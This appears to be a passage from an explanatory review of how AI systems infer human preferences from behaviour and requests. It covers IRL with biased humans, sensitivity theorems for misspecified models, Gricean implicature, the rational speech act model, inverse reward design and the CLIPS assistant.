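To check whether such conclusions are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for doughnuts or long walks. They had already seen two trips suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe, which made temptation an easy answer. The experiment also can't show that the participants were right, because Alice and Beth are drawings on a grid and have no real preferences. It shows that the program's assumptions match those people make about each other. Evans and colleagues chose those assumptions by deciding which planners to consider, which is how they get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences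 from errors.

One assumption is that impatience is a bias. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as what the person wants, so on their account Nora really prefers the concert. But she might reply that she really would rather go out tonight.

Steinhardt and Evans simulate how a model that leaves out hyperbolic discounting can mislead an observer over several days. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would start on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing. An observer who assumes rationality plus random noise therefore takes each idle day as evidence that she doesn't care about the paper, and is very confident of this after six days. A machine relying on that estimate might well delete the deadline if asked to clear her diary on day six. When she finally does the work, the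 estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the observer can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

### False beliefs

People also act on false beliefs, and an observer who assumes they know the facts will misread their preferences. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who thinks she knew it was closed might conclude that she wanted a walk. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may think it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a program that watches her reset them might infer that she likes resetting them.

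These errors are systematic for the same reason that Nora's impatience is. Someone who wrongly believes the cafe stays open until six will turn up at half past five every time. An observer can make a related mistake about options that never occurred to the person.

Evans and colleagues handle false beliefs by treating what the person believes as one more unknown. Suppose a noodle shop lies along Beth's long route and is closed today. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If she knew, her route is not evidence of how much she likes noodles. The observer now has to consider more explanations and can be less sure of any of them, but the correct one is now among them.

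A machine may misread people's preferences if it doesn't account for their false beliefs about the machine itself. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that robots often learn from people's feedback, which depends on what those people think the robot can do. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a robot will tip over on a fast turn may tell it to slow down, and the robot may infer that she likes things done slowly.

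### Getting the kind of bias right

No model will include every bias at exactly the right strength, but Nora's case suggests that it may not need to. Suppose the observer knows that she discounts hyperbolically but has the wrong k. From her 92%, the observer infers that the concert is worth 7.5 × (1 + k), which is 11.25 if k is assumed to be 0.5 and 22.5 if it is assumed to be 2. Both are far from the true value of 15, but both put the concert ahead of the film, as does any k above one third. An observer who ignores the delay in effect assumes that k is 0, which values the concert at 7.5 and wrongly puts it behind the film.

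*Human irrationality* reports a wider test of this idea. The researchers simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, shortsightedness, an aversion to losses and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check inferences against it. In one set of small artificial worlds, the observer had to assign a probability to each of 64 possible reward functions.

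When the observer assumed the Boltzmann rule and the simulated person had some other bias, the results were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. This can happen when the data make the observer confident of something false. In one example, a shortsighted person takes a small nearby reward because the larger one is too far away for her to consider. A Boltzmann observer assumes that she compared the two, so it concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

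When the observer assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, inference was in many cases much better than under the Boltzmann rule. Assuming a somewhat wrong kind of bias could also help. For example, some simulated people looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, while others discounted the future too steeply, and an observer who mistook one for the other still did better than one who assumed neither. These results come mostly from tiny artificial worlds in which each person has only one bias. Real people have several at once, some of which may not have been identified yet.

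An observer who doesn't know which biases to include could try to learn them from data, as Shah and colleagues did with little success in 2019. *Human irrationality* ran simulations with exact calculations instead of a neural network to measure how much a correct model of the bias could help, and found a large benefit.

### How accurate the model has to be

Small errors in the model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this, and also gives conditions under which small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Under those conditions, improvements in psychology would bring a machine closer to what people want. Both results concern an observer who picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely under an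 assumed model of the person.

The first theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range, such as the settings of a dial. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose preferences the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Her behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation, and her observed actions are the ones she is most likely to take.

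Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of any number from 0 to 1, which we can think of as a setting on a volume dial. The observer sees a person choose the very top of the dial once and infers that she likes high volume. In fact she likes low volume, but people who do also greatly overrate a thin sliver of settings at the top. The sliver is so thin that they rarely choose a setting in it, so the assumed model is almost perfect, but the only observation happens to fall there. The theorem relies on biases like this occurring exactly where the data are, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

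Their second theorem rules out quirks like this with a condition called strong log-concavity. Let θ stand for the numbers that define the person's reward function. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c, both for the real person and for the model. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again as θ rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never send her back to vanilla. Then, on average over the data the observer might see,

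(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person gets into. It is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability. Because the left side is a squared distance, the observer has to cut the model error to a quarter to halve the limit on the distance.

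This is less reassuring when c is small. For a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 and two options whose values differ by θ, c is about 0.2 if θ is at most 1, so the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If θ could be as large as 5, c falls below 0.007 and the multiplier rises to about 300, because the person picks the better option almost every time whether it is better by 4 or by 5. The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues give the example of a walker on a three-by-three grid for whom going up is best when a certain reward is small or large, but not when it is in between.

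They then tested how the errors grow in practice. In simulated mazes, a goal was worth 3 and a safer, closer stop was worth 1, and each step had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance and made for the goal too eagerly, while others were shortsighted and settled for the stop. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. The inference got worse only gradually as the person's behaviour departed further from the model.

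Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with ten real people, who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, treated it as the true human, and had an observer infer where the pad was. The observer's model of the human was at first a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation into that model, the estimates improved steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model could ruin them.

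This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer had to find only one number, the position of the pad, and already knew that the players were trying to land on it. The model also improved in a straight line towards the truth. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model but leaves out another that offsets it could make the model more realistic and the inference worse.

### Why other theorems are more pessimistic

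Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by how far apart the reward values are. Doubling all of someone's rewards changes the values a lot without changing her preferences, while changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 barely changes the value but reverses what she wants. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale from 0 to 1 on which two reward functions have distance 0 only if they rank all policies the same way.

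On this scale, they give an exact condition for when a wrong model is good enough. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose preferences are within ε of theirs. Nora's choices for tonight don't meet this condition, because they match those of a Boltzmann chooser who values the concert at 7.5, and that chooser ranks the two options in the opposite order from Nora.

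Skalse and Abate then show how easily the condition fails. Errors of about 0.5 on their scale are possible if the observer's discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, or if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. This holds for perfectly rational people and for Boltzmann choosers, and Skalse and Abate expect it to hold for nearly any sensible model.

Nora's bedtimes show why. Suppose she discounts exponentially when choosing a bedtime, with a γ of 0.9. She goes to bed early on 73% of evenings, so the value of an early night, including its effect on the next day, must be 1 higher than that of television. An observer who thinks her γ is 0.89 could explain this by saying that she hates being rested, valuing it at −1,000 a day, but enjoys an early night itself 891 more than television. With a γ of 0.89, the early night is then ahead by 891 − 890 = 1, which matches her behaviour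 exactly. With her real γ, it is behind by 900 − 891 = 9, so a machine that adopted this explanation and later learned the correct γ would try to keep her up.

The size of the mistake depends on the account being absurd. In general, the error is 0.01 times the value the account assigns to a rested day. If the observer already knew that television was worth 8 to her and an early night 0, only the value of rest would be missing, and an observer with the wrong γ would estimate it at 10.1 instead of 10. This explains much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues look for one unknown number in a setting they otherwise understand, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some out in advance might remove the worst cases, but the observer would have to be sure that the true one was not among them.

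Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny difference between someone's behaviour and the model can make the inferred reward function almost the exact opposite of the true one. This can happen when the person hardly cares which option they get. If an early night is worth 0.01 more to Nora than television, she chooses it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%. No realistic model is accurate enough to distinguish these two cases. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how strong preferences are, so it treats the two as complete opposites. But confusing them would make almost no difference to Nora, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

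### Assuming less about people's mistakes

Another response is to assume only a limit on how far people's behaviour falls short of the best possible, without modelling how they go wrong. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, propose this for machines that learn from several imperfect people who share a goal. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which each person's behaviour falls within a stated distance of the best possible. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set always contains the true reward function as long as the stated limits are correct.

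Nora's choices in the two situations can be treated as coming from two such people. Suppose the observer knows that she loses at most 5 per choice, on average, when the film is tonight. She takes the film 92% of the time, so the concert can't be worth more than 15.4. If the observer also knows that she loses at most 2.5 per choice, on average, when she books ahead, the concert must be worth at least 5.7. The range from 5.7 to 15.4 contains the true value of 15 but doesn't settle which option she prefers. It still reflects the observer's uncertainty better than the estimate of 7.5, give or take 0.07, which excludes the true value.

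Whether the range contains the true value now depends entirely on the limits. If the observer believed that Nora loses at most 2 when the film is tonight, the top of the range would fall to 12.2 and the range would exclude the true value. Kim and colleagues' method did better than the standard alternatives in a simulated maze and in training language models. But an observer can't say how much someone loses through her mistakes without already knowing something about what she wants.

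### People who are still learning what they like

People are often still learning what each option is worth to them, whereas so far we have assumed that they know, even if they choose badly. Someone new to a film service may try westerns, comedies and documentaries before she discovers that she loves thrillers. A system that treats her early choices as settled preferences will keep offering her westerns.

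Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from such a person. Their first model assumes only that she learns in the end. Her regret after T choices is

T × R(best option) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)],

where R(a₁) is how much she enjoyed her first choice, and so on. This is how much she has missed by not picking her favourite every time. She counts as a no-regret learner if her regret divided by T shrinks towards zero. If she tries forty films of different kinds and then watches only thrillers, her regret stops growing and she qualifies.

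An observer can find such a person's favourite simply by guessing that she most values whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who followed these guesses would collect a total reward at most 1 lower than hers.

An observer can't always learn how strongly a person prefers their favourite option. Suppose a viewer watches thrillers from the first night and never tries anything else. She may like all films equally or care only for thrillers, and she has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can avoid large errors in cases like this, however long the observer watches her. This matters once the thrillers run out, because the observer can't tell what to offer next or whether she would rather stop watching.

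The second model assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, using her current estimates of how much she will enjoy each option, and that these estimates improve over time. She still sometimes chooses options she likes less, and how often she does so shows how much less she likes them. The observer can count all her choices, including the early ones she made in ignorance, because those become a shrinking share of the total. If her estimates improve at a typical rate, the guaranteed limit on the observer's average error roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples. The guarantee is weak for options she rarely picks.

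It also depends on her continuing to choose things she knows she likes less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann rule describes people's limited abilities poorly, because following it perfectly would require her to know exactly how much each option is worth.

### Models that predict what people will do

With enough data, a machine may not need a theory of biases to predict people well. Researchers trained Centaur, a language model released in 2025, on people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicts what participants in such experiments will do, including their mistakes. But a model like this may not help to recover preferences, because a system can predict people well for the wrong reasons.

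Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that models her as working towards the goal could be right on all 100, but it may score below 99% if its model of her plan is slightly wrong. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would then favour the first system, even though it treats work she finds boring as something she enjoys.

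Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the better explanation to win in the end, because people who work towards a goal do it differently from people who enjoy the work, but they would not rely on this. For example, linguists had good grounds to believe that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the programs that best predicted the next word used only the words just before it.

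In IRL terms, a model like Centaur provides a policy but not a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to it, and even perfect predictions would not separate a person's preferences from her unknown biases.

The experiments behind such models may be more useful for this purpose than the models' predictions. Psychologists often tell participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible, and sometimes pay them for it. These experiments could supply the tasks with known rewards that Shah and colleagues needed for learning how people plan. However, people may not choose a career the way they play a ten-minute laboratory game.

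## What a request says beyond its words

A request is usually better evidence of what someone wants than behaviour such as when she goes to bed or whether she walks past a doughnut shop, but it still leaves most of what she wants unsaid. Someone who tells an assistant to "delete some of the old files" hasn't said how many or which ones to delete, or that the others should stay. The assistant has to infer this from her choice of those words over others. What a speaker conveys without literally saying it is called an implicature. The usual explanation treats speech as a kind of purposeful behaviour, so a listener infers wants from words much as an observer infers them from actions, and can make similar mistakes.

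### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced the term "implicature" with the example of a man who works in a bank. Someone asks a friend how the man is getting on, and the friend replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener may conclude that the man is the sort who would be tempted to steal, since the remark about prison would otherwise have no point.

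The listener is relying on what Grice called the cooperative principle: people say what the purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. Grice divided it into four groups of maxims. He wrote them for conversations that exchange information, but he thought the scheme should also cover attempts to direct what other people do. If you are helping him mend a car and he needs four screws, he expects you to hand him four, not two or six. The maxims apply to requests as follows:

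- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. If a woman asks an assistant to book a table for four, it can assume that nobody in the party needs a wheelchair ramp, because she would have mentioned it.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for. If she asks for the blue coat from the hall, she presumably believes that there is one there.
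- Relation: be relevant. If she tells someone sitting by an open window that she is cold, she probably wants it closed.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. If she says "cash the cheque and pay the builder", she wants it done in that order.

Speakers also convey things by failing to meet a maxim. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers "somewhere in the South of France", which is too vague to be useful. The listener assumes the speaker would have been more exact if he could, and concludes that he doesn't know the town. Similarly, a customer who asks a pharmacist for "something for a headache" probably has no particular medicine in mind.

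A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, for example by saying "delete some of the old files, or all of them if you like". Implicatures can also be vague. Several assumptions might make sense of the same remark, and Grice thought the speaker may then convey only that one or another of them is true.

All of this depends on people being cooperative. Grice thought they plainly are, most of the time, but he also wanted to show that cooperating is rational. He argued that anyone who wants to inform or influence others has an interest in making conversation work, and it works only if people broadly follow the maxims. He wasn't sure the argument could be completed. It seems strongest for requests, because people who ask for something usually want to get it.

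### The price of a coffee

Russell applies Grice's reasoning to a robot called Robbie. Harriet has stopped at a petrol station in the desert and sends Robbie to fetch a coffee, but the station has none. If Robbie treats the request as a goal to achieve whatever it takes, he sets off at three miles an hour for a town 200 miles away and returns ten days later with dried-out coffee.

A more cautious reading is that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, all else being equal. That is probably true, but it gives Robbie little guidance, because coffee costs money and he doesn't know how much she is willing to pay. Russell points out that Robbie can learn something about this from the request itself, since it would make no sense for her to ask if she thought there was no coffee nearby or that it was extremely expensive. Robbie can therefore infer that she expects him to find coffee at a price she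 is willing to pay.

Suppose she believes that a coffee costs $4. By asking for one, she shows that it is worth more than $4 to her, but her request doesn't change the relative chances of the values above $4. If Robbie thought beforehand that a coffee was a hundred times as likely to be worth $10 to her as $50, he should still think so.

Robbie can still draw useful conclusions about prices near $4. If he began by thinking that every value from $0 to $10 was equally likely, he should now think the same of every value from $4 to $10. There is then an 83% chance that she would still want the coffee at $5, and a 17% chance at $9. Russell suggests that if the nearest coffee costs $22 or is 200 miles away, Robbie should report back instead of buying it.

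These conclusions depend on what Harriet believed when she asked. If she had thought the coffee was free, her request would have shown only that she would like one. If she had thought it cost $40, her request would have shown that she was willing to pay that much. Her beliefs may also have affected what she asked for. Russell imagines that she just needs perking up and asks for coffee because she wrongly thinks the station sells it. She might be equally happy with tea or a cola, so Robbie shouldn't conclude that she especially likes coffee.

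### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the model as replacing his maxims with the single assumption that speakers choose their words to be useful to the listener. The calculation has three steps. In the formulas below, u is what the speaker says, m is what she might mean, P(m) is how likely that meaning is before she speaks, and ∝ means "proportional to".

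1. An imaginary literal listener L₀ rules out every meaning that doesn't fit the words and does nothing else: L₀(m|u) ∝ P(m) if u fits m, and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The speaker S prefers words that would lead this listener to the right meaning: S(u|m) ∝ exp(α[ln L₀(m|u) − cost(u)]).
3. The pragmatic listener L₁ reasons backwards from the speaker's words to her meaning: L₁(m|u) ∝ S(u|m) P(m).

In the second step, the speaker chooses an utterance by the Boltzmann rule again, with α in place of β. The value of an utterance is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the intended meaning, minus the effort of saying it. When α is 1 and effort doesn't matter, the speaker chooses words in proportion to that probability.

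Suppose a woman asks an assistant to delete some of the old files. She wants it to delete either all of them or some but not all, the two are equally likely, and she can say only "some" or "all". Literally, "some" fits both meanings, since deleting all the files includes deleting some of them. A literal listener therefore gives each meaning a 50% probability on hearing "some", but is certain of her meaning on hearing "all". When she wants all the files deleted, the listener is twice as likely to understand her if she says "all". If she chooses her words in proportion to that likelihood, she says "some" only a third of the time. When she wants to keep a few, she always says "some", because "all" doesn't fit.

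| What she wants deleted | Literal listener on hearing "some" | Chance that she says "some" | Pragmatic listener on hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| All | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The last column comes from comparing 100% with 33%, a ratio of three to one, so the pragmatic listener is 75% sure that she wants to keep some of the files. If she chooses her words more carefully, with an α of 4, the listener's confidence rises to 94%.

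Prior beliefs can outweigh the choice of word. Suppose the folder is full of junk, and the assistant was 90% sure before the request that the speaker wanted everything deleted. If she chose her words for a literal listener with no such expectation, the assistant should still be 75% sure that she wants everything deleted, even though she said "some".

The answer also depends on which other words she could have used. If she could just as easily have said "some but not all", she would usually have said that when she meant it. The assistant's confidence that she wants to keep some files would then fall from 75% to 50%, and the implicature would disappear. It returns only if the longer phrase is treated as more effort. With an effort penalty of 2, for example, the assistant's confidence is 70%. A modeller therefore has to decide which alternatives a speaker considers and how much effort each one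 takes, and these decisions can affect the inference as much as the words themselves.

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, calls the literal listener a dummy component, which gives the calculation a starting point without implying that such people exist. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that it is unclear where a literal listener fits into Grice's reasoning, and that a speaker who plans for one is naive. One reply is to add another round, in which the speaker plans for the pragmatic listener. When she means "all", she then says "some" only 20% of the time, so the next listener, on hearing "some", is 83% sure that she wants to keep some files. Goodman and Frank report mixed evidence on whether people reason this far. In one study, about 15% of participants showed signs of it.

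The basic model has better evidence. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, participants saw three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. They read "my friend has glasses" and knew that the speaker's only other option was "my friend has a hat". They tended to choose the face with only glasses, as the model predicts. In another experiment, participants bet $100 on which of several shapes a speaker meant, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions.

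But most of this research is about listeners. Goodman and Frank say that the model describes what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers, and that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question. A machine that infers someone's preferences needs to answer that question, because an interpretation that most people would share can still be wrong about the speaker.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

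An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot is also making a kind of request, and she will leave things out of it too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Her reward function works well on the maps she designed it for, which have dirt paths and lawns, but she never thought about lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows the function literally, it may go straight through.

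Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model Alice as a Boltzmann chooser who picks from all the reward functions she could have written:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV).

V is how well the robot would do on the designer's original maps, judged by the reward she intends, if it followed the reward she wrote. She is likely to write a reward with a high V, meaning one that produces good behaviour on those maps. The robot infers what she might have intended from what she wrote, just as the pragmatic listener infers a speaker's meaning from words.

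Suppose the robot thinks that each step on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice. Her original maps contained no lava, so all three possibilities lead to the same behaviour there, and her reward function gives the robot no reason to favour any of them. The robot can learn about grass from her reward function, because one that got grass wrong would have produced bad routes on those maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the inference from "some" to "not all". The woman with the old files could have said "all", which would have changed what her assistant did, so the assistant can learn from her not saying it. The robot can't learn from Alice's silence about lava in the same way, because nothing she wrote about lava would have made any difference on her maps.

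Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot handle this uncertainty by choosing the route that does best under the worst reward function it considers possible. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes round it. If the robot used the average value of lava, which is 0, it would still take a short cut through it. In simulations, even when the robot had no lava detector and had to rely on raw measurements of the ground, it ended up in lava much less often than a robot that took the reward function literally. It did less well when Alice's reward function depended on a program that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

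A robot that assumes the worst would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases. They also assume that her mistakes are random, so a designer who makes the same kind of mistake every time could still mislead the robot. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting a designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then combining them as evidence of what she wants. This makes her job easier in the environments she thinks of, but the robot can't learn from it what she would want in one that never occurs to her.

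### Seeing a lesson where there was none

People can also choose their actions to inform someone, as a surgeon does when explaining each step to a trainee. An observer who assumes this can learn more from their actions, but may be misled if they were only trying to do the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to assume that someone is teaching when they aren't, or to overlook it when they are.

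In one thought experiment, a robot watches someone walk to her destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is too, a person who isn't teaching the robot is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. If it takes her behaviour literally, it should now be 67% sure that grass is forbidden, but if it assumes she is teaching, it should be certain.

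If she wasn't teaching, grass is allowed on a third of the occasions when she takes the pavement. The robot that expects a lesson is wrong each time, because it is certain that grass is forbidden. If she was teaching, grass is always forbidden when she takes the pavement, yet the literal robot is only 67% sure of this. Its best guess is right, but it may waste her time by asking.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Let U(person, robot) be how well the two do together, where T stands for a person who teaches or a robot that expects teaching, and L for a literal person or robot. Then

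U(T,T) ≥ U(T,L) ≥ U(L,L) ≥ U(L,T).

The proof takes one step for each inequality. When the person teaches, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as any other, by definition. When the robot is literal, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, since otherwise she would have no reason to teach. When the person is literal, the literal robot does at least as well as any other. Therefore, whatever the task, a literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a literal person.

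Which robot to build still depends on how many people teach and how much the robot that expects teaching gains when they do. Suppose the four values, in order, are 10, 5, 5 and 4. If half of all people teach, the robot that expects teaching scores 7 on average and the literal robot scores 5.

Milli and Dragan therefore looked at data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a points penalty, and the robot had to work out which. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn by watching them, and that they would also earn that person's points. Many of this second group went out of their way to visit several safe colours, or repeatedly looped over safe tiles.

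The literal robot did clearly better than the robot that expected teaching when people weren't teaching, and slightly better when they were, though the second difference could be due to chance. The robot that expected teaching did no better with people asked to teach partly because only 70% of them fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone who wasn't teaching. In simulations, this mismatch cut its accuracy to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

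Giving the robot a model that predicted the participants better did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a better model of behaviour can even make inferences worse. To adapt their example to drinks, suppose three people want tea, and two of them ask for "tea" and one for "a hot drink". Six people want coffee, and four of them ask for "coffee" and two for "a hot drink". An accurate model predicts that coffee drinkers ask for "a hot drink" a third of the time, while an inaccurate one predicts two thirds. Both models are right about tea drinkers, and the observer wrongly assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular. When someone asks for "a hot drink", an observer using the accurate model infers a 50% chance that she wants coffee. An observer using the inaccurate model infers 67%, which is the true share.

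The inaccurate model does better here only because its error offsets another one, which is that the observer doesn't know coffee is twice as popular as tea. An observer who knew that would get the right answer from the accurate model. Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to build simpler robots that people find easier to teach than to build robots that expect to be taught.

### Careless, mistaken and uncooperative speakers

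Many people put less thought into their words than Grice's reasoning assumes. Goodman and Frank cite a large body of evidence that speakers are error-prone and tend to see things from their own point of view, and note that they often talk under time pressure. Suppose half of the people who ask an assistant to delete files choose between "some" and "all" at random. On hearing "some", the assistant should be 64% sure that the speaker wants to keep a few files, instead of 75%. If everyone chose at random, the assistant would learn nothing from the word. An assistant that assumes speakers are careful will be overconfident, and could delete too few files or too many.

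Other speakers choose their words carefully but have their facts wrong. A woman who asks an assistant to delete her old files may believe that she has a backup. If she does, her request doesn't show that she is willing to lose the files altogether. If the assistant knows that the backup failed, it shouldn't treat the request as permission to destroy the only copy.

A speaker may also know less than the listener assumes. The listener can infer "not all" from "some" only if the speaker knows whether "all" would be true. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) show that this inference can disappear when the listener knows the speaker could see only part of the situation. If she has opened only three of ten files and reports that some of the ten are out of date, she hasn't implied that the rest are current.

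Uncooperative speakers are harder to deal with. Some make it obvious, as in Grice's example of a person who says that his lips are sealed. Others break a maxim quietly and, he notes, are liable to mislead. In another of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that it is open, so a passer-by who knew that it was closed could send him there without saying anything false. Similarly, someone who asks a payroll assistant for a colleague's bank details "for Friday's transfer" invites the assistant to assume that there is a transfer and that she is responsible for it. An assistant is easier to deceive the more readily it fills in sensible reasons for a request.

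The basic rational speech act model can't interpret irony, even when the speaker is cooperative. If an assistant has just deleted the wrong folder and its user says "great, delete everything", she probably means that it should stop. *(RSA)²* (2025) proves that the standard model gives zero probability to any meaning that doesn't fit the literal words, so an assistant using it couldn't infer the right meaning from any amount of context. The paper proposes modelling a listener who also considers which rhetorical strategy, such as irony, the speaker might be using.

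The model needs a similar addition to account for politeness. Goodman and Frank describe versions in which speakers also want to be kind, which can explain why someone says "no hurry" when she would like the work done today. But someone who really is in no hurry would say the same thing, so the assistant needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as how the person reacted the last time a task took a week.

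## How AI systems interpret requests and when they should ask

If a woman carrying a box says "can you hold that door?", she means the door she is walking towards, not the one she has just come through. Her words fit both doors, but her direction shows which she means. An AI assistant can infer this by treating her words and her movement as evidence about a single goal. When the evidence supports several readings, the assistant has to decide whether to act on the most likely one or ask.

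### Combining words and actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a program that does this, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). They tested it mainly on a puzzle in which a person and a robot move around a grid. The person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The robot doesn't know which gem she wants. CLIPS works in five steps:

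1. Goal: it starts with a probability for each possible goal. With four gems, each gets 25%.
2. Joint plan: for each goal, it works out a plan for both of them, in which she might fetch one key while the robot unlocks a door. It assumes that she has such a plan in mind and follows it by the Boltzmann rule, so that she usually takes the cheaper steps.
3. Request: it assumes that when she speaks, she mentions a few important steps of the plan and leaves out the rest. A language model estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in the words she used.
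4. Update: it combines all this by Bayes' rule, so that P(goal | her actions and words) ∝ P(goal) × P(her actions | plan) × P(her words | plan).
5. Action: it chooses whatever has the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals she might have.

Suppose a robot has narrowed a person's goal down to the yellow gem or the blue one, which are equally likely, and she asks for "the red key". There are two red keys, one for each gem, so her request fits either goal. But she has just stepped left, which she would do 80% of the time if she wanted the yellow gem and 20% of the time if she wanted the blue one. The robot should now be 80% sure that she wants the yellow gem, and 94% sure if she steps left again.

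The third step lets the robot do more than she asks. In one puzzle, she asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS treats the request as a partial summary of her plan, so it picks up both.

The fifth step lets the robot help before it is sure of her goal. Suppose she asks it to unlock "the red door" when there are two, and it estimates a 60% chance that she wants the blue gem and a 40% chance that she wants the green one. Unlocking the first door would let her reach the blue gem in 6 moves but the green one in 20, while unlocking the second would let her reach either in 10. The first door would take an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 11.6 moves, compared with 10 for the second, so the robot should unlock the second. It should choose the first only if it is more than 71% sure that she wants the blue gem.

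### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The formula in the fourth step includes the person's actions but not the robot's, because the robot doesn't know the joint plan and so its own behaviour carries no information about her goal. An outside observer who believed that both were following the plan could learn from either one's actions.

A robot could become useless if it counted its own inaction as evidence of what a person wants. Suppose she would plan for the robot to stand still 90% of the time if she wanted a gem in the open, but only 10% of the time if she wanted a locked-up gem. The robot starts out thinking the two are equally likely, and it stands still for one turn because it hasn't yet worked out what to do. If it counted that turn as evidence, it would become 90% sure that she wants the gem in the open and doesn't need help. After a second turn it would be 99% sure,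 and it would keep standing still.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this with the do-operator, a tool from the mathematics of cause and effect. It marks the robot's actions as the robot's own choices, so the robot doesn't treat them as evidence of the person's goal. The robot can still learn from how she responds to them.

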